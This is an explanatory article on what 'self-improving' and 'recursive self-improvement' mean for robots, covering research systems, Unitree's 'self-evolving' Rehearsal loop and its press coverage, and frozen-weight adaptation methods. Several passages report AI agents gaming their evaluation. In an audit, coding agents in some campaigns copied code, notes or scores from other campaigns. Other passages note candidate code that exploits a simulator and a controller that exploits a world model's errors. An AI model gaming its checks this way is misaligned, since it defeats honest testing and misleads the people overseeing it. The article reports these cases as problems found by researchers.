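# What self-improving robots actually change about themselves, and how the term is used

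## What a robot can improve, and what makes improvement recursive

A self-improving robot gets better at its work through lasting changes that it, or software connected to it, makes in response to experience. Researchers and manufacturers use the phrase, along with "self-learning" and "self-evolving", for machines that practise a task unattended, fleets that pool their recordings, robots that learn the shape of their own bodies, and systems in which a language model writes the training code. Recursive self-improvement is narrower. It means that a system revises how it improves, and that the revised method then produces better improvements. A robot can get far better at grasping through practice without changing how it improves. The shared vocabulary obscures this distinction. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) observes that the same words often refer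 to changes at different levels of a system.

### How a robot learns a grasp

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey by Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), repeatedly uses the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. This example can illustrate most of the basic vocabulary of robot learning.

The arm is controlled by a policy, a learned controller that turns camera images, joint angles, force readings and often a written instruction into the next movement of arm and gripper. The policy is usually a neural network, and its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) treats control as a prediction problem in which the policy assigns probabilities to possible sequences of upcoming actions, given the current sensor readings and perhaps an instruction. Many current policies are vision-language-action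 models, or VLAs, such as RT-2, OpenVLA and π0. Engineers make a VLA by taking a model already trained on images and text and training it further on robot recordings until it outputs actions. The earlier training gives the VLA a wide knowledge of objects and words, which helps it find the cup but doesn't guarantee that the gripper closes in the right place.

A good deal of ordinary software surrounds the policy. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the word "harness" for everything outside the learned models that serves a task: prompts, memory, skills and tools, recovery logic, and the code that sends commands to the motors. The arm's harness might include a few lines of code that open the gripper, back off and try again after a miss.

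One recorded attempt at the grasp is called a rollout. Putting the cup back where it was before the next attempt is called a reset. A simulator resets instantly, but on a real table a person or a second policy that has learned to tidy up must do it, and the time this takes limits how much an arm can practise.

Imitation learning is one of the two main ways engineers produce a policy. The policy learns from demonstrations, which a person often records by steering the arm remotely. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the simplest version, behaviour cloning, as plain supervised learning. Training adjusts the weights until the policy reproduces the expert's action in each recorded situation. If the gripper drifts a little to one side, into a position that no demonstration covers, the policy may have no good action available and the error grows. One remedy is an intervention,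 in which a person takes over as the arm goes wrong. The correction becomes training data from a situation that the policy actually encounters.

In reinforcement learning, the arm attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempt, and training shifts the weights towards whatever earns a higher expected reward. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the example of a large reward for a stable grasp and a small one for an unstable grasp. On a real robot, the score has to come from a person who judges the attempt, a check written by an engineer (on the force at the fingertips, for example), or a success detector, which is a program or model that decides whether the attempt achieved the task. Luo and colleagues warn that an automatic check can miss an error that its sensors do not register, in which case training reinforces the error and the arm repeats it.

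### Where a fix can be kept

For now, people do most of the work of correcting robots' failures. According to *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), when a household robot fails, someone usually reviews the recording to find the cause, then reprograms the robot or gathers more training data. The same failure, such as an arm missing a cup, can have different causes, and each calls for a change in a different part of the system.

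If the policy never produces the small sideways motion that would turn a near miss into a success, its weights have to change, through corrections or further reinforcement learning.

A robot may also fail because it predicts wrongly, for example by mistaking a light touch for a firm hold. Some robots have a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen after an action, often as the next frames of video. Engineers can use it to compare possible movements in advance or to train the policy in simulation. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) improved such a model by letting a robot play. A vision-language model proposed small tasks based on the scene, a VLA attempted them, and the setup ran unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time. The researchers trained a world model on the resulting video and compared it with one trained on six hours of human demonstrations, which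 mostly show success and so contain little about how grasps go wrong. With six hours of robot play instead, visual error fell from 0.080 to 0.066 for predictions of missed grasps and from 0.090 to 0.078 for predictions of slips. These differences in picture quality are modest. More importantly, a policy trained inside the model then succeeded more often on the real robot, by up to 65%.

The arm may also have recovered from the same miss last week without recording how. In that case, storing the skill is enough, and the weights don't need to change. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from simulation. A robot found a radio on a table but repeatedly failed to reach it. A coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) checked the log of each step and found that the navigation target was within about 20 cm of the table's edge, inside the zone that the motion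 planner avoids to prevent collisions. The agent wrote a routine that tries other directions of approach. The general repair was added to the skill library only after a separate agent had reproduced the success, with a note describing the symptom and when to apply the repair.

*Zetta ζ* (2026) also keeps its fixes in the harness, as code that monitors attempts and recovers from trouble. This code is built up around a frozen policy, one whose weights do not change. In the paper's results, which all come from simulation, success rises towards what it calls the frozen policy's capability ceiling. The phrase fairly describes the limit on this kind of repair. Better timing and retries get more out of the movements a policy can already make, but if every grasp it produces lets a cup slip, choosing among those grasps won't help.

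The remaining thing to improve is the procedure that decides what the arm practises and how its attempts are scored. More practice helps little if training keeps collecting grasps that the arm already makes well, or rewards a touch as though it were a hold. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment that separates the effect of this procedure from skill at the task. Two specialist policies, trained with different reinforcement-learning methods, each learned to pick up a real cube with a 100% success rate within two hours. Each specialist then supplied 200 recordings of successful attempts to train a separate general-purpose policy, using the same recipe. One generalist picked up the cube in 30 of 30 trials and the other in 16 of 30. The better recordings came from a specialist that took over after the generalist had been moving for a while, so they included recoveries from the awkward corner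 positions that the generalist gets into. Because the two specialists were equally good at the task, the whole difference came from how the researchers had set up the data collection.

### The learner and its improvement procedure

Han and colleagues express the distinction in two equations. The learner, $x$, consists of the policies, predictive models and skills that make up what the robot can do. The improvement procedure, $\varphi$, is whatever selects experience, turns it into feedback, produces updates and accepts or rejects them. The experience available in round $t$ is $D_t$.

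$$x_{t+1} = U_{\varphi_t}(x_t, D_t)$$

This equation describes learning. The robot's next state comes from its present state and its new experience, by way of an update $U$ that the present procedure governs. A second equation allows the procedure itself to change, through a revision $R$ that draws on the same experience:

$$\varphi_{t+1} = R(\varphi_t, x_t, D_t)$$

In ordinary robot learning the second equation stands idle: $\varphi_{t+1}$ equals $\varphi_t$, round after round, however much $x$ improves. Recursion enters when a system revises $\varphi$, keeps the revision, and then uses it in the first equation to produce later updates. Whether the revision does any good is a separate matter, since a new scoring rule can easily be worse than the old one, and only a comparison of the learning that follows can settle it. (Published schemes for grading these systems differ over how much of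 the procedure must change, and what test it must pass, before the word "recursive" applies.)

Whether a component belongs to the learner or to the training procedure depends on its use. A world model is part of the learner when it helps the arm choose its next movement, and part of the procedure when it generates practice for training. A change in the numbers inside a training program does not count as a revised procedure if the program is running as written.

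Luo and colleagues make slightly finer distinctions, which help in describing the arm. Adding one corrected grasp to the training data is a repair, while the rule that picks which failed grasps to correct is part of the learning procedure. The improver is whoever or whatever rewrites that rule, and it may well be an engineer. If reinforcement learning tunes the grasp under a fixed penalty for slipping, the grasp gets better but the penalty stays the same, however long training continues. A search that adjusted the penalty based on the training results would be changing the learning procedure.

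A report that a robot has improved itself leaves open what changed (the weights, a world model, a stored skill, some other part of the harness, or the procedure) and whether the change outlasted a reset. Two systems that Han and colleagues cite, RoboMonkey and CycleVLA, correct an attempt in progress. RoboMonkey samples several candidate actions and checks them, while CycleVLA predicts failure and backs up. These corrections can save the grasp, but they don't improve the next attempt unless something persists.

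It also matters who or what made the change, and the surveys disagree about how much people may contribute. Zhou and colleagues withhold the term "physical self-improvement" if a human writes anything into the models, the harness or the procedure. Luo and colleagues allow people to demonstrate, correct, reset and approve, and ask whether experience leaves a change that later attempts or later learning can use. The looser rule covers many more working robots, but one then has to say what people supplied in each case, since they nearly always supplied something. Yin and colleagues' robot could fetch stray objects back into reach by itself, but people still monitored it occasionally and reset scenes. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* reports 123 rounds of automated work on a simulated kitchen task, during which people could repair the testing software but not a skill.

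### From thinking machines to self-editing code

The idea of recursive improvement began outside robotics. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument depends on how broadly Good defined the machine's abilities. Good called the work speculative and offered no blueprint.

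Nearly forty years later, Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) supplied a mathematical blueprint. Schmidhuber calls conventional learning algorithms "hardwired" because they may improve a policy but do not modify themselves. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which could be a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms describing the hardware, the environment, the rewards and the machine's own code. It looks for a rewrite of that code and a proof that making the rewrite now will bring more expected future reward than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the option of making a better rewrite that the search might find later, so the proof also shows that rewriting now is better than waiting. When the search succeeds, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the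 software, including the proof searcher.

The proof is hard to get. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must skip any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, because the axioms are too weak or time runs out. For the arm, the axioms would have to describe friction, wear and the shapes of cups well enough to prove that an edit helps, and nobody has such axioms for a kitchen.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing. The system begins with one coding agent built on a language model with frozen weights. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent examines logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version then takes a coding test and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Over 80 rounds the best agent's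 score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second benchmark, Polyglot. The added features were fairly ordinary, such as viewing a file by line numbers or making several attempts and picking the best.

The control experiment matters more here than the scores, which came from models that newer ones have long surpassed. The researchers ran the same process but had the original agent make all the modifications. Gains came early and then tapered off. Letting improved agents make the modifications evidently helped, so the second equation applied, but only in part, because the language model's weights, the upkeep of the archive and the rule for choosing parents stayed as people had set them.

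This arrangement works because the test and the self-modification are both coding tasks, so an agent that gets better at repairing other people's code also gets better at repairing its own. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, points out that this is special to coding, since learning to write better poems would not make an agent any better at editing its program. It also notes that a fixed, handwritten step in the earlier system generated the instruction for each self-modification. The researchers therefore put the part that does the task and the part that does the modifying into a single editable program. The modifying part improved, and its improvements carried over from one domain to another. The language models were frozen and the tests fixed throughout, and the researchers do not claim to have shown improvement that accelerates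 itself.

A grasping policy outputs only movements, which cannot open a file, rewrite a reward function or change the rule for choosing the next practice task, so getting better at grasping gives it no more access to its training code. Better grasping does help later learning in one way, because a more capable arm reaches new situations and records more useful data. In RoboCat, a generalist policy that Luo and colleagues discuss, versions adapted to a new task collect data for training the next generalist, but the methods for labelling the data and training on it stay fixed.

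To revise the recipe, a robot needs a component that can edit it, such as a coding agent that reads the record of missed grasps and rewrites the training software. This component improves the arm by diagnosing failures and writing code. Improving the arm's grasp does not make the component better at either task, unless what it learned from earlier repairs also changes how it makes later ones.

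## Unitree's "self-evolving" robots and the language of self-improvement

On 22 October 2026, Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, presented a project of roughly this kind at a conference in Hangzhou. In the project, called Unitree Rehearsal, AI agents write and test the software of the company's humanoid robots. Wang called it "self-evolving", and press reports describe the steps in enough detail to compare them with that label.

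### What Unitree disclosed

Teaching a humanoid a new skill is slow. Engineers collect data, train models and adjust the behaviour, and a skill that works in the laboratory may need reworking elsewhere. Wang wants to automate that cycle. According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, AI agents search research papers, write control code for the robots, test the code and train in simulation. The best results are then checked on real robots. A separate evaluation system scores the outcome, with human input where needed, and the score is used in the next round.

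The scoring step matters most because the loop keeps whatever scores well. Wang's account of it changed within two months. On 20 August, the day after Unitree's shares began trading in Shanghai, he described AI writing the control code while people evaluated and scored it, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *宇树王兴兴：在推动物理AI机器人模型研发* (2026). In October he described an AI model doing the scoring, according to *宇树科技王兴兴：我很害怕浪费每一天* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. People may have gone from judging every result to judging only some, or Wang may have described an unfinished system differently.

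In the two equations, the control code is part of the learner, $x$, while the agents, the simulator and the evaluation system are part of the procedure, $\varphi$. In the loop as disclosed, the agents do not rewrite the evaluation or the rule that picks candidates for the real robots. But if an agent found a better training method in its paper search and kept using it in later rounds, it would be changing part of the procedure. Wang does not say whether this happens.

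Wang also expects the loop to work better as the underlying AI model gets stronger, and he linked this to the rapid progress of general-purpose models. Unitree has been testing one of these, OpenAI's GPT-6, on its robots. If Rehearsal speeds up because another company releases a better model, the robots will improve faster, but the loop won't have improved itself.

### The headlines and the missing results

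TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* (2026) said the humanoids would improve on their own, "without any input from human engineers". The same article later says that people will still give feedback and assess performance. The French edition, TechRadar's *Unitree prépare des robots capables de s'améliorer seuls* (2026), rules out only direct human intervention at each step. A Vietnamese headline, Báo Mới's *Robot hình người sắp biết tự viết mã, tự cải thiện*, said humanoid robots would soon know how to write their own code and improve themselves.

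All three make it unclear who writes the code. In the disclosed loop, software agents write it, the humanoid runs it, and the evaluation system scores the result. TechRadar also quotes Reddit users who saw "the beginning of The Matrix", with robots running code that people don't understand. The system Wang described is far from that, but the commenters have a point about its direction, since Báo Mới reports that the final goal is a fully automated cycle.

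Xataka judged the disclosure closer to a proof of concept than to a finished method. Unitree had not yet shown that the loop is efficient, which would require a comparison with the time and cost of engineers teaching the same skill. Nor had it shown that skills transfer or that they succeed in the real world. Its video showed robots using GPT-6 to map routes and plan movements without training for each task, but did not show how consistently they could repeat this in unfamiliar places. Wang said that robots in internal tests had also painted and played the board game Go without specific training. These demonstrations are evidence about GPT-6, not the Rehearsal loop, because a robot that needs no training for a task has not used the loop to learn it.

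The harder problem is contact with objects. In August Wang said that current models can roughly carry out a moving or sorting task, but that errors in the last few centimetres or millimetres make success rates collapse. In October he still described precise assembly, in which the robot adjusts position and force as it works, as a challenge. Xataka also cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks, though they did much better in simulation. A loop that screens candidates in simulation will therefore pass some code that exploits the simulator's simplified contact and fails with real objects.

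Two weeks later, on 5 November, Wang told a forum covered by Global Times (2026) that automated self-improvement had moved more slowly in robotics, including at Unitree, than in large AI models. Systems for large models can collect and label data, train, generate metrics and optimise themselves with less human help. Much of that work happens on files, whereas a robot must also move something, in a setting that may be unpredictable and with machinery that can fail.

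Wang's answer is to use more robots. He called a test fleet of 10,000 entirely manageable in cost and technology, and predicted that the automated loop would then accelerate "like a snowball". IT之家 reported that Unitree had built only about 10,000 to 20,000 units of its G1, which Wang called the world's best-selling humanoid, so such a fleet would equal at least half of that total. More robots would certainly produce more tests, but the snowball image also implies that each round of tests would make the next more productive, and Wang gave no measurements to support that.

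At the same forum, Wang announced that two Unitree robots had fought each other fully autonomously, with a world model choosing their actions from live camera images. Autonomy here means that nobody steers the robots during the fight. It is easy to confuse with self-improvement, but a robot with frozen weights could fight autonomously for a year without getting better.

### Four meanings of "self-improving"

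Labels such as "self-evolving" currently carry at least four meanings.

In the plainest sense, a self-improving robot learns from its own trials. In a June 2026 preprint, *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained three models on videos of people: a policy, a model that predicts what an action will do, and a model that estimates how close a scene is to success. The robot then attempted tasks, and the system used its successes and failures to adapt the two predictive models to its body. For each failure that looked recoverable, the system proposed corrective actions, ranked them by predicted result and trained the policy on the best ones. Success across seven real tasks rose from 40% to 81% without anyone intervening to correct the failures. The policy improved, but the method for learning from failures was still the one the researchers had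 designed.

A robot can also improve through data that other robots or people collected. Wang described this kind of improvement in October 2026 when he predicted that more robots in the field would yield more real-world data, better models and more skills. The American company Figure gathers its data from people, through an app that records human activities and had received about 37.5 million videos, according to TechRadar. A robot updated with such data may not have attempted anything itself, so the "self" that improves is the fleet or the company that trains its models.

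Unitree Rehearsal, as announced on 22 October 2026, belongs to a third group, in which the development process is automated. Agents take over work that engineers used to do, such as reading papers, coding and debugging. This changes the robot's software, but a large team of human programmers would change it in the same way.

The most ambitious meaning is a machine that redesigns itself, including the part that does the redesigning. The closest example with a known date is still the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, which has no body. The Reddit users who thought of *The Matrix* read Unitree's announcement in this sense. A humanoid would fit this meaning only if the agent that rewrites the robot also rewrote itself.

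Short news items often give too little detail to tell which meaning applies. CGTN's *China-developed self-evolving AI enables robots to think like humans* (2025) describes WoW, a world model from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center and two universities, as enabling robots to "imagine, verify and self-correct". This could mean that the system revises a prediction before the robot moves, or that the model retrains on its corrected predictions. Only retraining would have a lasting effect.

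### The "self-aware" robots of April 2026

Coverage of a Swiss study used the language of self-improvement for a different kind of work. Researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, wanted to teach a task once and have robots with different bodies carry it out. Even robots built for similar jobs normally need separate programming, because their joints are arranged differently and have different ranges of motion. EPFL's *How to teach the same skill to different robots* (2026) explains the researchers' method, called Kinematic Intelligence. They used motion capture to record people placing, pushing and throwing objects, then converted the recordings mathematically into general movement strategies. They also classified the physical limits of different robot designs, including how far the joints reach and which positions a robot must avoid to stay stable. The software uses this classification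 to fit the general strategy to each body.

In the main demonstration, a person pushed a wooden block off a conveyor belt onto a workbench, placed it on a table and threw it into a basket. Three different commercial robots reproduced the sequence, and the system still worked when the researchers changed which robot did which step. That could save a factory a lot of reprogramming. But in EPFL's account, the robots don't practise, score their attempts or revise how they learn. People supplied the demonstration and the information about the robots' bodies.

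NPR, the American public radio network, reported the study in April. Its written story, NHPR's *'Self-aware' robots can learn complex tasks by watching humans* (2026), describes Kinematic Intelligence as a robot's "built-in awareness" of how its body can move safely, and raises the question of whether a robot that can correct itself and teach others is self-aware. Susan Schneider, who studies AI at Florida Atlantic University, answered that impressive learning does not amount to consciousness. The broadcast went further. In the transcript from The Public's Radio, the host spoke of the risk in "letting robots be in charge of their own learning", and the reporter said that the robot "knows how to teach itself to improve". The study describes a good way of translating one human lesson for several machines, but a listener would reasonably picture a machine that sets its own lessons.

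### "Recursive" in the titles of papers

Researchers also use the language of self-improvement loosely. In October 2026, several groups put "recursive self-improvement" or its abbreviation, RSI, in the titles of papers about quite different systems.

In *Embodied Turing Machines*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent build a library of ordinary programs that control a two-armed robot. The programs locate objects in the camera images and compute every movement, so no AI model runs during the task. The agent wrote, tested and debugged the library without human involvement, under fixed rules. One rule barred tricks that work for only one arrangement of objects, and changes entered the library only if they improved results without harming other tasks. The finished library succeeded in 70.24% of attempts across the 42 tasks of RoboDojo, a robot benchmark. The programs relied on object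 shapes, camera models and the table height, all published by the benchmark. "Recursive" here refers to the library, which grows by building on itself, while the agent that writes it stays the same.

The system in *EmbodiedRSI* (2026) changes the code and skills around a robot model. It keeps competing explanations of what went wrong, chooses the physical experiment that should best tell them apart, and uses the result to update the code and skills together.

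Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Anything*, apply the term to work without a robot arm, including software repair, laboratory planning and the search for better chemical reactions. In the repair test, a fixed coding model proposed fixes. The success rate was 26.3% with a static checker, 29.2% when a world model chose which fix to run, and 31.2% after that world model had adapted to the results. The goals, scoring and acceptance rules stay fixed during a run. Cui and colleagues count a system as recursive if it keeps its updates and they shape its later interaction and learning. This standard is easy to meet, and RoboCat would meet it because its versions collect data for their successors.

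*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) sets a stricter test, requiring a change to the improvement procedure itself. Hu and colleagues' library does not obviously meet this test, because the agent writes version ten by the same rules as version two. Luo and colleagues find evidence in existing studies of better behaviour, easier later learning and even improved learning procedures, but conclude that recursive gains still need dedicated verification.

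### The case for the broad usage

The looser vocabulary has a reasonable defence, and *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes close to making it. In the system it describes, a coding agent writes a manipulation skill, reads the record of the skill's failures in simulation and produces the next version from the last. The paper states openly that the recursion applies to the skill and not to the agent, whose weights, prompts, tools and way of diagnosing faults stay fixed. The process is still recursive in the ordinary mathematical sense, because each version of the skill comes from the one before. Researchers who work on software agents already use the term for loops that improve prompts, tools or memory around a frozen model.

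The loops are also real, and substantial parts of them run without people. Hu and colleagues' agent did the programming and debugging itself. In ENPIRE, coding agents rewrite training code on real hardware. Even when the improvement procedure is fixed, a robot's behaviour may change considerably between human inspections.

To check whether building on earlier versions helped, Bai and colleagues also compared repaired skills with skills that the same agent wrote from scratch, using object layouts the agent had not seen. The repaired version was better in all eight controlled campaigns (a campaign is one full attempt to produce a skill for a task). Most of the advantage came from starting with the previous version, and feedback on its failures seemed to add a little more. The result was less clear when they compared the best of several repairs with the best of several fresh drafts, with the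 repair better five times and worse three times.

The loop was often unnecessary or insufficient. To pass, a skill had to succeed on at least 95 of 100 new layouts with no safety aborts, such as a dropped object or an arm outside its workspace. Seven skills passed, covering four of the seven tasks, and five of those skills passed as first drafts, without repair. In 18 campaigns on the other three tasks, the agents produced no passing skill. On the hardest task, the skills succeeded on 78 to 95 of 100 layouts, but every campaign had at least three safety aborts.

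People also had to monitor the process. Bai and colleagues audited 58 campaigns from an earlier version of the setup and found that in five, the agent had read and copied code, notes or scores from other campaigns on the same machine. They discarded those campaigns, confined each agent to its own files and started again.

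## Deployed robots that adapt with frozen weights

Bai and colleagues' coding agent repairs a skill between attempts, but a walking robot that steps onto ice has only a fraction of a second to adapt. The best-known way to adapt this quickly leaves every weight frozen. A policy's output depends on its inputs as well as its weights, so if one input carries information about the ice, the same weights will produce a different gait.

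### Rapid Motor Adaptation

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) applied this idea, which they called Rapid Motor Adaptation, to the Unitree A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot. An earlier method needed four to eight minutes of walking data to adapt to each new setting, and a robot that cannot yet walk on rocks would spend much of that time falling. Kumar and colleagues therefore did all the training in simulation, in two phases.

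The first phase uses information that is available in simulation but not on a real robot. At each moment, the simulator provides 17 numbers, $e_t$: the robot's mass and where that mass is centered, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction, and the local height of the ground. A small network, $\mu$, compresses these into eight numbers, $z_t$. The walking policy, $\pi$, receives $z_t$, the body's state $s_t$ (joint angles and speeds, tilt, and which feet are touching the ground), and its previous action.

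$$z_t=\mu(e_t),\qquad a_t=\pi(s_t,a_{t-1},z_t)$$

Reinforcement learning trains both networks together. The reward favours walking forward at up to 0.35 metres per second and penalises wasted effort, jerky motion and hard impacts. The penalties have to start small, because the simulated robot learned to stand still when they were applied in full. This phase took about a day on a desktop computer.

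A real robot has no way to measure $e_t$, but it does record the commands it sent to its joints and how the joints moved, and the difference between the two depends on the load and the ground. In the second phase, another network, the adaptation module $g$, learns to estimate $z_t$ from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second.

$$\hat z_t=g(s_{t-50},\ldots,s_{t-1},\,a_{t-50},\ldots,a_{t-1})$$

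The simulator provides the correct $z_t$, and training minimises the squared error $\lVert\hat z_t-z_t\rVert^2$. If the training records came only from a robot walking with the correct $z_t$, they would include no stumbles. The researchers therefore ran the policy on the module's own estimates, which were poor at first, and paired the resulting stumbles with the correct values.

Both networks are frozen once they are on the robot. The module updates its estimate ten times a second, and the policy uses the latest estimate to send joint commands a hundred times a second.

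The module does not estimate the payload in kilograms. Different combinations of load and motor strength can have the same effect on the legs, and the policy needs only enough information to choose the right action. In simulated tests, a version that estimated the physical quantities themselves succeeded in 56.5% of trials, compared with 73.5% for RMA. A policy given the true $z_t$ reached 76.2%, so the module recovered nearly all the useful information from half a second of history. Without the adaptation module, the RMA policy succeeded in 52.1% of trials.

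The real A1 carried up to 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate, although training had covered payloads only up to 6 kg. With the module turned off, it rarely fell but stopped making progress above 8 kg. With the module on, it also crossed an oily plastic sheet, with plastic wrapped around its feet, in 90% of runs. In one of these runs, the estimate shifted as the feet began to slip and stayed shifted while the floor was slippery, but the gait returned to roughly its old rhythm. On a hiking trail, the robot got down a flight of stairs in 70% of trials, although its training had included no stairs. The indoor comparisons used only five trials per condition, so small differences mean little. The robot had no vision, and sudden drops on stairs or several obstructed legs at once could still make it fail.

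The robot keeps none of this adaptation after a reset. Even while it walks, the estimate lasts no more than a second, because new movements keep replacing the old ones in the history. If the A1 returns to the same oily sheet the next day, it has to slip again before it adapts. Han and colleagues put this kind of adaptation at L0, the bottom of their scale for self-improvement, and Zhou and colleagues do the same on theirs.

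Researchers have since applied the two-phase recipe to other machines. *CoRMA* (2026) uses it for assembly work, where the module reads a history of forces and estimates, for example, whether a part has made contact or is likely to jam. *HEFT* (2026) uses it for a full-size, remotely controlled humanoid that carries heavy loads. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) returns to explicit physical quantities. Its module estimates how far each joint can still move and how much mass the trunk is carrying, and in simulation it identified an abrupt change within 0.4 seconds. On a Unitree Go2, the method kept the robot walking with a fully locked leg or a 5 kg payload, where policies without adaptation failed.

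Training a policy this way, across a wide range of physical conditions, can make its movements too cautious. *TAM* (2026) compared an ordinary pushing policy with an RMA-style one on a real arm, after adding a separate module that corrects the motor torques. The module helped both policies, but the ordinary one did better. The RMA-style policy turned the gripper less (about 250 degrees in total, against 334), which the paper attributes to the wider range of conditions in its training.

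*FADA* (2026) identifies a more basic limit. Even when a frozen policy infers what is different about a new setting, it can respond only in ways it learned in training. For humanoids, FADA keeps the motion planner frozen and uses a few recordings from the new setting to retrain the part that turns planned motions into motor commands. This lets the robot learn responses that were missing from its original training, but the weights of the retrained part are no longer frozen.

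### Memory that lasts for an episode

Half a second of history is enough for a policy to detect a heavy load, but too short for it to learn from a fall. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) lengthened the history to as much as 18 seconds and trained one policy on a huge range of computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. In training, the simulated robot could make several tries within one episode, and the reward counted all of them, so the policy got more reward if it used early failures to do better later.

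The Skild AI researchers then ran the policy on real robots it had not encountered before. When they locked one knee of a walking Go2, the robot tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs within two or three seconds. In a harder test, they made a robot balance on two legs with no ankle motors. It fell on the first try, but the record of the fall stayed in the policy's memory, and on the third try it walked stably. Such a memory remains when the robot is stood up again, but is lost when the episode ends because the policy cannot access earlier episodes.

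Robot arms adopted this approach later. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), most VLAs use only current observations. Long histories are slow to process, and a policy trained on them may learn to rely on past details that are irrelevant to the right action. A VLA without memory can therefore miss a grasp and, if the scene looks the same, repeat the mistake.

Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, gave a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence two kinds of memory. One holds up to 54 seconds of recent camera images, which show how the last attempt went. The other is a running text summary that records which parts of a long job are done, for up to fifteen minutes. Two of their tests required the robot to adapt after a failure. In one it picked up chopsticks from a table of unfamiliar height, and in the other it opened a fridge when it wasn't clear which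 way the door swings. People supplied corrections after failures, and the researchers trained the policy on these with each failed attempt still in its memory. The policy learned to try a different height or pull the other side of the door. A version without memory improved much less from the same corrections, because it had no record of which approach had just failed.

The written summary omits failed attempts by design. In the training demonstrations, a person usually picks up a bowl in one attempt, so a record of three failed pickups would be unlike anything the policy had seen. The robot loses both memories when the episode ends. Torne and colleagues leave memory over weeks, months or years of deployment to future work.

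### Weights that change while the robot works

*RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) adds small networks to GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA. The weights of these networks, called "fast weights", change at every step while the robot works. Only the rest of the model's weights, the "slow weights", stay frozen during use.

At each moment $t$, the slow weights compute three summaries of what the robot is seeing and doing: a key $K_t$, a value $V_t$ and a query $Q_t$. One small training step then updates the fast weights $W$ so that their network $f$ gets better at producing $V_t$ from $K_t$.

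$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla_W\lVert f_{W_{t-1}}(K_t)-V_t\rVert^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The policy then passes the query through the updated network, and the output, $f_{W_t}(Q_t)$, helps determine the next movement. In effect, the network stores the episode in its fast weights, and the policy uses the query to retrieve information from them. This calculation uses no reward. The updates train the fast weights to store information, and earlier training of the slow weights made that information useful.

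The memory covers about 8,000 time steps, or more than four minutes. On three assembly tasks, RoboTTT averaged 79% on a score for partial completion, against 42% for the original GR00T. It finished a ten-stage, five-minute assembly in two of ten trials, and no other model finished it in any trial. It also succeeded in six of ten trials at building a circuit after watching one video of a person assembling it.

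The comparison model GDN has a memory but doesn't train any weights during use, which helps separate the effect of fast weights from the effect of having any memory. GDN averaged 56% on the assembly tasks and never succeeded from a video. But when people pulled off parts that the robot had already fitted, it put them back in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 33 for RoboTTT and 21 for the original GR00T. For that kind of recovery, having a memory evidently matters more than how the memory works.

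Jiang and colleagues also describe "on-the-fly policy improvement", in which the robot turns a failure into a correction without human help during use. It learned to do this from failed attempts that people had taken over and corrected. In training, the fast weights were updated on the whole attempt, including the mistakes, while the policy learned to imitate only the corrections. This raised RoboTTT's score on a toy-car task by 36%, mostly because the robot recovered better after a wrong movement. Every new rollout starts from the same learned initial weights, $W_0$, so a robot that has just worked out how to hit a screw begins the next car without that experience.

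Later systems refine what the fast weights store. *Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies* (2026) trains them to keep only what the robot cannot recover from its present view or from another memory. *M²AdaptVLA* (2026) adds a memory of forces and twists at the arm, and updates that respond to changed contact conditions. It succeeded in 82.71% of attempts on average across eight real tasks, about 31 percentage points above the best alternative. However, the two memories slow each decision.

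In RoboTTT, "test-time training" means this temporary memory. Jiang and colleagues note that other robotics papers use the same phrase for collecting data on a new task and retraining the whole model, which can make lasting changes.

### Steering a frozen policy

A small trained controller can also change what a large frozen policy does. Many current policies generate a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. With the weights fixed, the scene and the noise determine the movement, so choosing the noise means choosing the movement. A method called DSRL uses reinforcement learning to train a small network to choose the noise. *Dream to Remember* (2026) describes the large policy as part of the small network's environment and the noise as the network's action. The paper trains the small network inside a world model instead of on the robot, which reduces the number of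 robot trials but allows the network to exploit the world model's mistakes.

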